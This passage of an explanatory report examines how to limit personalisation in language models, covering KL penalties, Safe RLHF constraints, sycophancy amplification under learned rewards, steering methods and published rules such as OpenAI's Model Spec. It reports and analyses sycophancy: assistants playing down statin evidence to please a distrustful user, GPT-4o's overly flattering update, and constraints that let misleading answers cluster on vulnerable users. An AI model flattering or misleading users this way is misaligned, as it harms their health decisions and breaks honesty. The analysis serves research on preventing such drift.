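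The terms $\pi_0(y)e^{r_u(y)/\beta}$ add up to some number $Z$ instead of 1. Dividing them by $Z$ turns them into proper probabilities, $\pi^*(y)$, and the right-hand side becomes $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the divergence from $\pi^*$ depends on the choice of $\pi$. It can't be negative, and it is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so the best personalised model is

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(r_u(y)/\beta\big).$$

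Personalisation multiplies each answer's unpersonalised probability by a factor that depends on how much the user is predicted to like that answer. A large $\beta$ brings all the factors close to 1.

For the statin question at $\beta=1$, the answer that plays down the evidence has a weight of $0.2\times e^{2}=1.48$, and the balanced answer has a weight of 0.8. The probability of the answer that plays down the evidence is therefore $1.48/(1.48+0.8)$, or 65%.

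| $\beta$ | Factor $e^{2/\beta}$ | Probability of playing down the evidence | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 1 | 20% | 0 |
| 4 | 1.65 | 29% | 0.02 |
| 3.71 | 1.71 | 30% | 0.03 |
| 2 | 2.72 | 40% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 7.39 | 65% | 0.47 |

A developer who wanted to cap the probability of the misleading answer at 30% could solve for $\beta$. The odds of that answer start at 1 to 4 and can rise to at most 3 to 7, a factor of 1.71. So $2/\beta$ can be at most $\log 1.71=0.54$, and $\beta$ must be at least about 3.7. Multiplying the user-specific reward by a weight $\lambda$ would change the exponent to $\lambda r_u/\beta$, so in this set-up halving $\lambda$ has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

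The calculation depends on the assumed gap of 2 points. If the system's estimate of the gap rises to 4, the probability at $\beta=3.71$ rises to 42%, and the cap no longer holds. $\lambda$ has the same weakness in a more severe form.

A more basic problem is that a limit on divergence doesn't distinguish between kinds of change. Suppose this user also likes short answers, the unpersonalised model gives a short answer 20% of the time whatever it says about the evidence, and the inferred preference for short answers is also 2 points. At $\beta=1$ the assistant gives short answers 65% of the time, which is probably welcome. At $\beta=3.71$ it does so only 30% of the time. The developer has kept the medical content near the unpersonalised level by giving up most of a harmless adaptation. Shortening the reply and slanting the evidence add the same amount of divergence because the unpersonalised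 model is equally unlikely to do either.

### A cap on a measured cost

To treat the two changes differently, a developer has to specify the one that matters and measure it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) does this for harmful answers in general, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on raters' choices described earlier. Raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Their helpfulness judgements train a reward model, and their harmlessness judgements train a cost model $c(x,y)$. The assistant then learns to maximise its reward while keeping its average cost below a threshold $d$.

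In the statin example, the cost could be 1 for playing down the evidence and 0 otherwise, with $d=0.3$. The standard way to solve such a problem, the Lagrangian method, turns the threshold into a penalty:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(y)-\mu\,(c(y)-d)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Training raises the multiplier $\mu$ while the average cost is above the threshold and lowers it, though never below zero, while the cost is below the threshold. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes adjusting the model and the multiplier together, with a KL penalty that stops the model from moving too far from its starting point.

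At $\beta=1$, the multiplier settles at 1.46, and the assistant plays down the evidence exactly 30% of the time. It still gives short answers 65% of the time, because the constraint doesn't penalise them. If the inferred gap grows from 2 to 4 and training continues, $\mu$ rises to 3.46 and the cap holds. This kind of constraint suits the problem better than a larger $\beta$, but it depends on a cost model that can recognise slanted accounts of the evidence. Someone also has to decide which behaviours to penalise, which the next section discusses.

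Dai and colleagues wanted the constraint to hold for every answer, but that is hard to guarantee, so they applied it to the average instead. Suppose 1,000 people ask about their medicine and 100 of them seem to distrust it. An assistant could mislead all 100 and none of the other 900 and still meet a 10% limit on misleading answers. Ordinary training might scatter the violations more or less at random, but a personalised assistant would tend to concentrate them on people whose profiles make misleading answers earn more reward. Those people are also the most likely to stop taking the medicine.

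*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls a related problem "safety compensation". In its formulation, an answer is safe if its cost is zero or less, but the constraint applies this limit only to the average cost. An extremely cautious answer with a cost of −3 can therefore offset a harmful one with a cost of 3, even if they go to different people.

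Researchers have proposed stricter versions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) note that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint, and they add a probabilistic guarantee. This gives more confidence about the average, but the 100 distrustful patients could still receive all the misleading answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another method, RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs instead of only its mean. For personalisation, a simpler remedy might be to apply the 10% limit separately to the distrustful patients and to everyone else, provided both groups are large enough to measure.

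### A common limit set by the most permissive user

If a company set the threshold $d$ by what all its users agree on, it might have no limit at all.

Lin and Brown show why in an appendix on more general safety rules. Suppose that all users agree on what counts as a cost but differ in how much of it they will tolerate, and write $\zeta_z$ for the tolerance of user $z$. The only thing they all reject is a total cost above the highest tolerance among them. Lin and Brown call the resulting rule the "threshold-based safety consensus":

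$$\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\;\le\;\max_z \zeta_z,$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action taken.

Three users might accept an assistant that plays down medical evidence in 5%, 10% and 100% of its answers, respectively. The consensus limit is the highest of these, 100%, which rules out nothing. Adding users can only raise the maximum, so the rule gets weaker as the crowd grows, and a service with millions of users almost certainly has someone who would accept anything. Lin and Brown offer the definition to describe what a crowd's choices have in common, not to advise on where to set limits, and they acknowledge that larger crowds are more likely to include people with inconsistent safety standards. Still, this is a good reason not to expect preference data alone to produce a usable common limit. Using the strictest user's limit would be too restrictive, because one person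 who tolerates nothing would decide for everybody. A limit in between can work, but it would no longer be a consensus because someone would have to choose it.

Even a limit that rules something out can fail when an assistant mixes behaviours. Lin and Brown's example has two steps and a total limit of 1. One behaviour adds 1 to the total at the first step and the other adds 1 at the second, so each is within the limit. An agent that uses the first behaviour for the first step and then switches reaches 2. In a conversation, one style of answering might omit a warning from the opening reply and another might omit a different warning from the follow-up, so an assistant that changed style halfway would omit both. Keeping to one behaviour for the whole conversation solves this but makes the assistant less adaptable.

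### When a learned reward increases agreement

The statin example assumes that the user's reward favours the worse answer. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on a learned reward will make a model agree more often with people's mistakes. They study the pooled feedback that companies use for everyone, but the mathematics applies to any reward, including one fitted to a single user.

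Take a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct. Let $p$ be the share of agreeing answers before training. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ the same average over the correcting ones. (Shapira and colleagues define $\beta$ the other way up, so that a larger value means stronger optimisation.) Training then changes the probability of agreement by

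$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

With $p=0.2$, $m_1=7.39$ and $m_0=1$, this comes to 0.45, so agreement in the statin user's case rises from 20% to 65%, as before. Agreement increases exactly when $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$. If the optimisation is weak, agreement increases when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when $p$ is near 0 or 1, so a preference changes the answer much less when the unpersonalised model already answers consistently. If that model played down the evidence only 1% of the time, the same 2-point preference at $\beta=1$ would raise that to 7%. Better factual training for all users may therefore help the statin user as much as a tighter limit on personalisation.

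Strong and weak optimisation can even have opposite effects. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 4, perhaps because it is unusually warm, while every correcting answer scores 1. Correcting answers score higher on average, and under weaker optimisation ($\beta=4$) agreement falls slightly, from 20% to 19%. Under stronger optimisation ($\beta=1$), the rare high-scoring answers become likely enough to raise agreement to 37%. A developer who tests a personalised assistant at one strength can't assume that the result holds at another.

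The bias must enter through the people who compare answers. A rater may favour the agreeing answer because it seems kinder, or because the rater shares the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. This matters here because when a reward model is learned from one user's own choices, that user always does both.

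#### The smallest correction

To stop the drift, Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. They require that the trained model agree no more often than it did before training. Of all the models that meet this condition, they choose the one closest in KL to the model that training would otherwise have produced. With $\beta$ as defined above, the penalty is

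$$\mu = \max\!\left(0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right).$$

In the statin example, the penalty is 2, which equals the advantage that the user's preferences gave to playing down the evidence, and the probability returns to 20%. In the example with the rare warm answers, the penalty is 0.85 at $\beta=1$ and zero at $\beta=4$, where there is no drift to correct. This is the Lagrangian penalty with the threshold set at the unpersonalised model's own rate. It lowers the scores of all agreeing answers by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking of correcting answers, so a user who likes brevity will still get a short correction.

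The correction only prevents an increase in agreement with false beliefs. If the unpersonalised model misleads 20% of the time, the corrected one will too. The correction also depends on knowing which beliefs are false and on reliably detecting agreement. Shapira and colleagues expect detection to be difficult, since agreement may consist only of selective framing and training can exploit a detector's mistakes. Computing a separate penalty for each prompt takes too much computation to be practical, so they suggest a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This limits agreement on average, but agreement can still increase on some prompts.

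Shapira and colleagues tested their explanation of sycophancy but not their proposed fix. For factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. On about 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. On the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, picking from more answers made the winner agree with the user more often, and on the others it made correction more common. This is good evidence that the reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers predicts which way behaviour will drift. It doesn't show how large the gaps are in personal reward models, which might be worse for the reason given above. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier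 work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward did reduce sycophancy, but neither group measured whether the smallest correction preserves more usefulness than a cruder one.

An assistant can also personalise by generating several candidate answers and picking the one that best fits the user's inferred preferences. The number of candidates limits how strongly those preferences can change the answer. If the statin user's reward is always highest for the misleading answer, the assistant gives that answer whenever it is among the candidates. That happens 20% of the time with one candidate, 59% with four and 89% with ten.

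### Limits applied while the model writes

Changing $\beta$ or $\mu$ in training requires retraining the model, which is impractical for millions of users. Steering avoids this by acting on each token (a word or part of a word) as the model writes. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* uses this approach for safety, making the trade-off between reward and cost as the model writes the answer instead of during training. Drift and Context Steering, the two best-known methods for steering towards an individual, came out of research on making personalisation stronger, and that is the goal in their published tests.

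#### Drift

*Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same formula, $\pi\propto\pi_0\exp(r_u/\beta)$, and builds the user's reward from named attributes such as "concise" or "emotional".

1. A small language model reads an answer twice, once with the instruction "You are an AI assistant" and once with "You are an emotional AI assistant". If the answer is more probable under the second instruction, it counts as emotional.
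2. The system computes these scores for answers the user chose and answers the user rejected. Attributes that are stronger in the chosen answers get positive weights $p_i$, and those stronger in the rejected ones get negative weights.
3. While the large model writes, the small model computes how each attribute would change the next token, and the system adds these changes to the large model's own scores:

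$$h = h^{\text{LLM}}+\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i p_i\,(h^{i}-h^{\text{base}}).$$

The $h$ terms are logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The team considered about 40 attributes and used seven when generating answers.

With 100 choices from each user simulated by GPT-4, Drift's answers beat the ordinary model's in 61 to 63% of comparisons, while the best rival method won 55 or 56%. The judges were a GPT model and reward models trained on the simulated users' full data. The win rates therefore measure how well the answers suited those users, so a slanted answer that suited a user better would count as a win.

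Kim and colleagues report that, as a side effect, the method raised entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is, from about 0.27 bits to 0.63. They note that this makes the text more varied but also makes the model more likely to pick unreliable tokens, and they recommend restricting the model to the most probable tokens. The method also needs an extra run of the small model for every attribute at every token, and both models must divide text into the same tokens.

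In principle, $\beta$ could serve as a bound here, but a limit on each token only loosely limits the whole answer, whose divergence is the sum of the divergences at its tokens. If each token contributes an average of 0.01 nats, a 300-token answer accumulates 3 nats. That is enough for the personalised model to always give a kind of answer that the unpersonalised model gives 5% of the time. By comparison, the 30% cap in the statin example allowed only 0.03 nats for the entire answer.

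The named attributes may be more useful for safety than $\beta$, because a developer can inspect them and delete one that encourages flattery. Kim and colleagues also suggest blocking attributes that could lead to harmful content, and filtering finished answers with a separate safety model, but they did not test either measure.

#### Context Steering

He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, need no reward model. At each token, their method runs the same model with and without the information about the user. The difference between the two sets of scores is the influence of that information, and the developer can scale it:

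$$h_\lambda = h_{\text{without}}+\lambda\,(h_{\text{with}}-h_{\text{without}}).$$

At $\lambda=0$ this gives the unpersonalised answer, and at $\lambda=1$ it gives the answer the model would write with the profile in its input. (He et al. start the scale at −1, so their values are one lower.) The formula is the KL solution in another form, with the profile's effect as the user-specific reward and $\lambda$ in place of $1/\beta$.

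Suppose that adding the profile raises the chance of playing down the evidence from 20% to 50%. If we treat the whole answer as a single choice, the odds of playing it down are $\tfrac14\times 4^{\lambda}$. The probability would be 33% at $\lambda=0.5$, 80% at $\lambda=2$ and over 98% at $\lambda=4$. Keeping it under a 30% cap would require $\lambda$ below about 0.39.

Settings of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 would limit personalisation, but He and colleagues were mostly interested in increasing it. In their user study, 15 people each rated 70 film descriptions for how personalised they were to a favourite genre. The ratings rose with $\lambda$ (correlation 0.67), but participants weren't asked whether the more personalised descriptions were better or more accurate. For someone who enjoys comedies, the unpersonalised model described the science-fiction film *Blade Runner 2049* in plain factual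 terms. At the strongest setting, it described the film as having wordplay and called one actor's delivery "over-the-top and campy". He and colleagues present this as a successful adaptation, though someone choosing a film might feel misled.

They did check factual accuracy separately, on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions. It fell by at most 4.6% at $\lambda=4$, and irrelevant or false statements in the context didn't reduce it further. This is reassuring about simple facts, but questions with definite answers are a poor test of selective emphasis. A model could answer them all correctly and still describe a bleak film as light relief, or mention a statin's side effects and skip its benefits. The method also takes about twice as much computing as ordinary generation and tends to run into numerical problems at $\lambda=5$ and above.

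He and colleagues came closest to a safety test when they used the method against bias. They gave the model a context telling it to avoid bias and amplified that context's influence, which reduced bias in the answers. This test strengthened an instruction the developer wrote, so it doesn't show how well the method weakens a preference the system inferred.

For the statin user, the main obstacle is that a single $\lambda$ applies to the whole profile, so lowering it to 0.39 weakens "likes short answers" along with "distrusts statins". He et al. show that the method extends to several pieces of context, each with its own setting, with the computation required growing in proportion to their number. A developer could then leave brevity at 1 and set distrust to 0. However, they say it is unclear how to make different pieces of context guide different parts of an answer. This user needs that, because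 the distrust can be allowed to shape the opening of the answer but not the sentence about heart attacks.

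## Which behaviour may differ between users, and who decides

A developer who wants to cap slanted medical answers at 30% must first decide that slanting the evidence is harmful and that shortening the reply isn't. Most people would probably agree with that decision for questions about statins. They would agree much less about religion, politics or diets, but somebody still has to set the limit for those topics.

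### What is at stake

Kirk and colleagues list nine benefits and eleven risks of personalised language models, some for the user and some for society. Users can finish tasks with fewer prompts, get answers suited to what they already know, and feel more in control of the technology. People whose values differ from the model's defaults have the most to gain. When asked what a wedding looks like, for example, one earlier system prioritised Western customs. Speakers of neglected dialects and people with disabilities could also get better service.

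The risks to the user include the unpaid work of giving feedback, over-reliance, reinforced biases, unwanted profiling, unhealthy attachment and loss of privacy. The risks to society include polarisation, targeted fraud, unequal access, lost jobs and higher energy use.

Kirk and colleagues don't rank these risks or estimate how likely they are, and they note that benefits and risks are often closely connected. A very useful assistant encourages dependence, and a sympathetic one encourages people to disclose more than they should. Kirk and colleagues also expect more profiling and invasion of privacy when a system infers traits, and stronger selection bias when it relies on explicit ratings. Replacing inferred preferences with stated ones would therefore reduce profiling and invasion of privacy but increase selection bias.

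Much of this list, which dates from 2024, rests on analogies with social media and recommender systems, so it is more useful as a guide to possible risks than as evidence that they occur. Limiting the influence of inferred preferences would also address only some of these risks. It could reduce bias reinforcement, and perhaps polarisation, but it wouldn't reduce energy use or job losses, and privacy depends as much on what data a company collects as on how the company uses it.

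### Three tiers of decisions

Kirk and colleagues propose that three parties set the bounds, each within the limits set by the one before.

1. The law rules out some content for everyone. Their examples are incitement to genocide and child abuse material, which no user should be able to obtain through personalisation.
2. Companies and developer communities decide about behaviour that is legal but risky for society or disputed. One developer might let users align a model with far-right or far-left values, while another permits only centrist positions.
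3. Users decide the rest, such as reading level, style and what the assistant remembers.

If $C$ is everything a model is able to do, $L$ what the law permits and $O$ what the organisation allows, users can freely adjust whatever lies in all three:

$$Z = C\cap L\cap O.$$

The framework establishes who makes the final decision but gives companies little guidance on what to decide. If no law forbids an assistant from playing down the evidence for statins to a patient who distrusts them, the company decides whether to allow it. Kirk and colleagues list profit, alongside ethics and community norms, among companies' motives for setting such limits. If flattered users come back more often, the company has a commercial reason to permit flattery. It can do so simply by not acting, because anything it doesn't restrict is left to the user by default. A strict company can also lose users to a more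 permissive one.

### Style, values and facts

Gârbacea gives more guidance on what the bounds should contain. She sorts behaviour into three classes, which would apply to the statin user roughly as follows.

| Class | Her examples | For the statin user |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly appropriate to personalise | Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise | A short reply in plain language |
| Requires safeguards | Value-laden topics, sensitive content, vulnerable people, emotionally charged contexts | Starting with the worry about side effects, and telling the user why |
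| Must remain universal | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, misinformation, content that harms third parties | What the drug does to the risk of a heart attack |

The safeguards in the middle class are transparency, user control, a way to contest what the system has learned, and measures against reinforcing harmful patterns.

Under her test, an assistant's behaviour may differ between users only if it mainly affects the user rather than other people. This resembles John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which Kirk and colleagues read as permitting personalisation as long as it harms nobody else.

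Gârbacea's test fits her own examples imperfectly. She counts factual accuracy as external, although a false answer about a man's own medicine mainly harms him. She counts emphasis as internal, along with style and tone, but an assistant can mislead the statin user through emphasis alone, by writing four paragraphs about muscle pain and one clause about heart attacks.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a man tells his assistant never to contradict him about his health. If he then claims that statins do nothing, Gârbacea would not let the assistant agree, because facts must stay the same "regardless of stated user preferences". But the assistant could obey him without writing anything false. If he asks for a low-salt recipe and mentions that he has stopped taking his statin, it could give him an accurate recipe and not mention the drug. For a heart patient, a warning about stopping the drug is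 safety-critical, so the assistant should give it despite his instruction. If he had mentioned taking vitamin C against colds, silence would do little harm and might be good manners. Many mistaken beliefs about health fall between these two cases, and the test doesn't tell a developer when the assistant has to speak up.

Suppose a religious woman asks an assistant to answer from within her faith. It can accurately report what her church teaches about forgiveness, or about the age of the Earth if it makes clear whose teaching it is. But if she asks how to treat a son who has left the faith, the answer affects him, so under the test it should be the same for every user. Most moral advice is about how to treat other people, so giving every user the same advice would replace her church's morality with the developer's. Gârbacea is unlikely to want this, because she allows personalisation on value-laden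 topics with safeguards. An effect on other people therefore can't be enough to require that a behaviour be the same for every user.

A committed supporter of one party might ask an assistant to summarise a new policy. Every sentence in a favourable summary may be true, and the summary mostly affects only that reader. But if the assistant writes such summaries for millions of people, supporters of different parties will read different accounts of the same policy. Kirk and colleagues point out that individual effects accumulate into societal ones. The summary therefore passes the test if we consider its effect on one reader but fails if we consider the effect on all readers, and the test doesn't specify which effect to consider.

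The last case is a woman who once had an eating disorder, likes strict diets and asks for one. The danger is to her alone, and Gârbacea is inconsistent about harm to the user. In her table of the three classes, she bars content that harms third parties, which would not cover this user, but in her text she bars content that could harm "users or third parties". She probably means the broader wording, since it fits her view that safety must not vary.

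The broader wording creates a different problem, because the same meal plan may be fine for most people who ask and dangerous for this woman. Giving everyone the same answer would either endanger her or deprive the others of the plan. To keep her safe, the assistant has to treat her differently, using a fact about her past to depart from her preferences. The only standard it can apply to everyone here is that the answer shouldn't harm the person who asks for it. The assistant also has to know about her illness, which is less likely if the company keeps health information out of its memory to protect privacy.

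### The rules that companies publish

OpenAI publishes its part of the middle tier as the Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition assigns every instruction one of five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025), and these levels determine what an inferred preference can change.

| Level | Who can change the rule | Can an inferred preference change it? |
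|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, within a conversation | No |
| System | OpenAI | No |
| Developer | The company that builds an app on the model, explicitly | No |
| User | The user or the developer, explicitly | No |
| Guideline | The user or the developer, explicitly or by implication | Yes |

An assistant can depart from a guideline because of "contextual cues, background knowledge, or user history", but it can change a user-level default only on an explicit request. OpenAI also stated that in its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, personalisation should never override any principle above guideline level, and that people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. So an inferred distrust of statins might change the order of topics in an answer, but it shouldn't remove the warning about stopping the drug.

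Gârbacea sorts behaviour by whom it affects, whereas OpenAI sorts it largely by how clearly the user asked for a change. OpenAI's approach is easier to apply because a system can record whether a request was explicit much more reliably than it can predict who will be harmed.

OpenAI encourages outside developers to follow these consumer commitments but doesn't require it, so a health app built on the same model could treat its users differently, within OpenAI's usage policies. OpenAI can also vary the rules at system level by characteristics such as age. For example, its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers. The company chooses this difference, and the teenager's preferences don't affect it.

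#### The edition of October 2026

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi found that the levels of authority were fundamentally unchanged and that the general limit on personalisation was still in place. The revision adds a section on using context, memory and personalisation in proportion. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a user comparing job offers who once mentioned wanting predictable hours. The model may use that priority, provided it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it.

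OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed rules on style. According to Infobae, it now wants style to follow each user's preferences, inferred from the user's feedback and context. OpenAI is stricter about viewpoint. A user may explicitly ask for an answer from a particular perspective, but the model must not infer such a wish from what it thinks the user would like to hear.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who said in an earlier conversation, "I'm a committed Democrat", asks about a Supreme Court decision on federal agencies. The good answer describes what supporters and critics of the decision argue, while the bad one adopts the critics' view without being asked. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* adds that the user can still get a partisan account by asking for one. According to Clubic, OpenAI's stated aim is that users never have to wonder whether they would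 have got a better answer without personalisation.

This rule settles much of the believer's case, because she asked for a perspective. The party supporter asked only for a summary, so the model should give both sides. The rule protects people only from slants they didn't request. If millions of voters ask for partisan summaries, they will get them, and the rule doesn't address the cumulative effect.

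thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The Democrat is a fair illustration, because few people would defend the bad answer. A harder case would be a user who never asks for partisan coverage but has praised it for months. Under the new rules this praise counts as evidence about style and not about viewpoint, and the two are hard to separate. A phrase like "made it much harder for federal agencies to do their jobs" is livelier than "limits deference to agency interpretations", and it also takes a side.

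Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec is a constitution, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes as a set of written principles that guide the model's behaviour. thezvi sees a widening contrast between the two documents, with OpenAI relying on rules of action and Anthropic emphasising character and virtue. Each approach has a drawback for personalisation. An outsider can check whether a model broke the rule about inferred viewpoints, but a model that only follows rules may do badly in a case that no rule anticipates, such as that of the woman with the eating disorder. A model with good character might handle her case better, but it is harder to say in advance what it would do, or to prove afterwards that it failed.

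#### Rules and behaviour

Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model follows it. Before GPT-4.5 came out, OpenAI wrote that it wanted its models to be a "firm sounding board" and not a sponge for praise, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*. Yet an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow such rules, recounts OpenAI's explanation that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped make the model more flattering, even though the Model Spec discouraged this.

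Eighteen months later, on the day it published the new Model Spec, OpenAI released an update to make GPT-6 in ChatGPT less flattering, according to the release notes collected in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The update covered free users and those on the cheaper Go plan. For Plus and Pro subscribers, it changed only the model they may fall back to after reaching their message limit. CNA reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec.

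### The charge of paternalism

A critic could call all these bounds paternalistic, because a company decides that adults may not have the answers they want and then gives them answers that reflect the company's values. Kirk and colleagues provide some of the best support for this objection. They count control over the model's behaviour as a benefit to the user, and they criticise the defaults that a bound returns the user to.

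The objection is weak when applied to limits on inferred preferences. If the system infers that someone distrusts statins and ignores that inference, it hasn't overruled any decision the person made. Someone who wants a sceptic's account of the evidence can ask for one.

Stated preferences are different because a bound on them overrides a choice the user has made, such as the man's request never to be contradicted. He arguably loses very little, since he can still stop taking the drug and just can't get the assistant to agree with him about the facts. It is hard to say the same of the woman who wants a strict diet. If the assistant withholds the plan to protect her health, it restricts what she can do, which is paternalism in the ordinary sense. Whether that is justified depends on how dangerous the plan is and how sure the assistant can be about her condition.

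In passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI tries to take a position between obedience and paternalism. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think again. It can point out, for instance, that someone may regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. The main question is whether respecting people means following the wish they have now or the one they would have on reflection. OpenAI wants the model to help people reflect and then follow their actual wish, within OpenAI's other rules. This works for the email but less well for the man who wants no contradiction, because he has asked the assistant not to prompt him to reflect.

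None of this answers the complaint that a company wrote the rules. Gârbacea replies that bounds can gain legitimacy through open deliberation and processes that people can contest, just as legal systems make rules for citizens who disagree about values. OpenAI wrote in *Collective alignment* (2025) that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, and it surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. They largely agreed with the Model Spec, and the company adopted some changes where they didn't. This is a small step towards the process Gârbacea describes, but it is still far from a legal system, because OpenAI ran the survey and decided what to do about the results, and its users had no body to appeal to.

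Gârbacea also argues that forcing everyone into a system built for majority preferences is itself a form of manipulation, through homogenisation. This stretches the word, since an answer written for everybody can't exploit one person's weaknesses. But she is right that a company that refuses to personalise still imposes values, even if users who share the majority's tastes notice it less.

### The loss of shared standards

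The opposite objection is that bounded personalisation still permits too much. If the model behaves differently for every user, nobody can audit the system, regulate it or hold the company accountable, because there are billions of systems to examine. Fair treatment also becomes hard to verify when no two people receive the same answer.

Gârbacea argues that a system can adapt its style and emphasis to each user while keeping the same commitments to accuracy, safety and ethical behaviour for everyone, so she considers the choice between personalisation and consistency a false dichotomy. She adds that today's shared models already behave inconsistently across users and contexts, so personalisation within good bounds might make them more consistent.

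Her reply is right in principle but leaves out how much work checking takes. An auditor can test an unpersonalised model by asking it questions, but to test a bound on personalisation, the auditor must ask the same questions under many different profiles and see whether the medical claims stay the same while the wording changes. Ten yes-or-no entries give 1,024 possible profiles, so 100 medical questions would produce 102,400 answers. A program could generate these easily, but a person or another model has to judge whether a change of emphasis amounts to a change of fact. Real memories are also free text, so an auditor can only sample them and may miss the rare combination that makes an assistant drop a warning.

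This kind of auditing also needs access that only the company can give, so Gârbacea calls for independent audits of personalised systems, and for regulators to write new rules on manipulation, privacy and fairness. Without outside access, each company would check for itself whether it was keeping its promise of "bounded personalisation", and the GPT-4o episode gives reason to doubt that this is enough.

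### Limits that users set themselves

Users can set some of the bounds themselves. Gârbacea wants them to be able to see what a system has learned about them, correct it, delete it, reset the whole profile, or opt out. They should also be able to state preferences explicitly, and these should override inferred ones. Stating a preference does more than deleting an inference, because the system may infer a deleted entry such as "distrusts statins" again from later questions, whereas an instruction such as "never assume that I distrust my medicines" should continue to apply.

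Controls like these work well against mistakes, because users often know what they like better than the system does. They also take effort, and Kirk and colleagues worry that this effort will fall unevenly, since people from minority communities may need to change more defaults before the assistant suits them. Users also can't correct inferences they can't see, and these include most of what a model has absorbed through training.

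They work much less well when the user likes being flattered, as many people apparently do. Suppose the system has recorded "prefers agreement" for three users.

- One never wanted agreement and had only chosen answers that happened to be right. He deletes the entry, and the control has done its job.
- Another enjoys agreement but would rather know the truth. She writes an instruction asking for correction. It will help her only if it continues to outrank the thumbs-up she gives to flattering answers.
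- The third looks at the entry, finds it accurate and leaves it there.

The assistant still flatters the third user, even though every control has worked as intended. Gârbacea suggests that systems can learn what people want their preferences to be, since many would rather not live in a filter bubble. That helps the second user, but the third may not want different preferences. If so, any limit on flattery has to come from the company or the law. Switching personalisation off may not help him either, because the default model can also be sycophantic, as GPT-4o was.

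Even the second user can undo her own rule, because later instructions override earlier ones with the same authority. In a similar case in the new Model Spec, a user tells the assistant not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate cake. The assistant should check first, and place the order if the user confirms the exception. Clubic reports that it should order cupcakes for the user's child's class without asking.

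thezvi would like people to be able to bind themselves more firmly, at least with a rule that takes considerable trouble to undo. The case for this is stronger with flattery than with cake. Someone ordering a cake knows that they are breaking their rule, while someone who holds a false belief doesn't experience the correction as the help they once asked for. It looks like the assistant being wrong, and they have every reason to tell it to stop. A firmer rule would hold at that moment, but it would also hold when the assistant really was wrong and the user was right to object.

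## When a stored preference should not be used

Nobody objects when an assistant gives a vegetarian meat-free recipes. The same preference becomes a nuisance if it turns up in an answer about a heart drug. To keep it out, an assistant needs a bound on when a preference may act. For a question $q$ and a set $M$ of stored items, let the gate $g(q,m)$ be 1 if item $m$ may influence the answer and 0 if it may not. The assistant then answers from

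$$\hat{r} = f_\theta\big(q \mid \{m\in M : g(q,m)=1\}\big).$$

If every gate is 0, the answer is unpersonalised. A single weight such as $\lambda$ strengthens or weakens all of a user's preferences on every question, whereas a gate admits or excludes one preference on one question.

A preference is relevant if it helps answer the question the user asked. A user's distrust of statins is relevant to a question about statins, so a relevance test doesn't replace the limits on facts discussed earlier.

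### Five reasons to leave a preference out

In PersonaMem-v3, Jiang and colleagues distinguish four forms of over-personalisation: irrelevance, inappropriateness, fatigue from repetition, and sycophancy. They treat outdated preferences as a further problem, and their simulated users can also tell a feed to stop showing a topic. Leaving sycophancy aside, this gives five reasons not to use a stored preference, each of which requires the system to have different information.

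| Reason | Example | What the system has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | The user's diet comes up in help with a spreadsheet | What the question needs |
| Outdated | The user started eating meat again last spring | When the preference was current |
| Sensitive | A draft email to the user's boss mentions that she hates her job | Who will read the answer |
| Withdrawn | The user deleted "vegetarian" and the system inferred it again from an old recipe | That the user deleted it |
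| Repeated too often | Every dinner suggestion opens with a reminder that the user is vegetarian | What earlier answers have used |

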